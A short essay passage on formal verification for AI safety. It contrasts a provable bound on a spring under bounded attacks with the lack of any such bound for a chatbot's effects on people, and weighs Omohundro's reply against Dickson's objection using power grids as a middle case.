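An attacker could push the weight, so engineers can't assume that its energy is constant. If they know that pushes can add at most 0.5 joules in total, they can use E = 1 and prove a limit of about 14 centimetres. This works because one number captures everything that matters about an attack on the spring, and nobody has found such a number for the effects of a chatbot's conversations with millions of people.

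Omohundro's reply therefore works for some physical systems, but Dickson's objection still holds for behaviour that depends on people. Power grids fall in between because their physics is well understood but the weather, customers and attackers are unpredictable. A verified AI controller that performed well on a real grid for several years would be much stronger evidence against Dickson's objection than another verified kernel.
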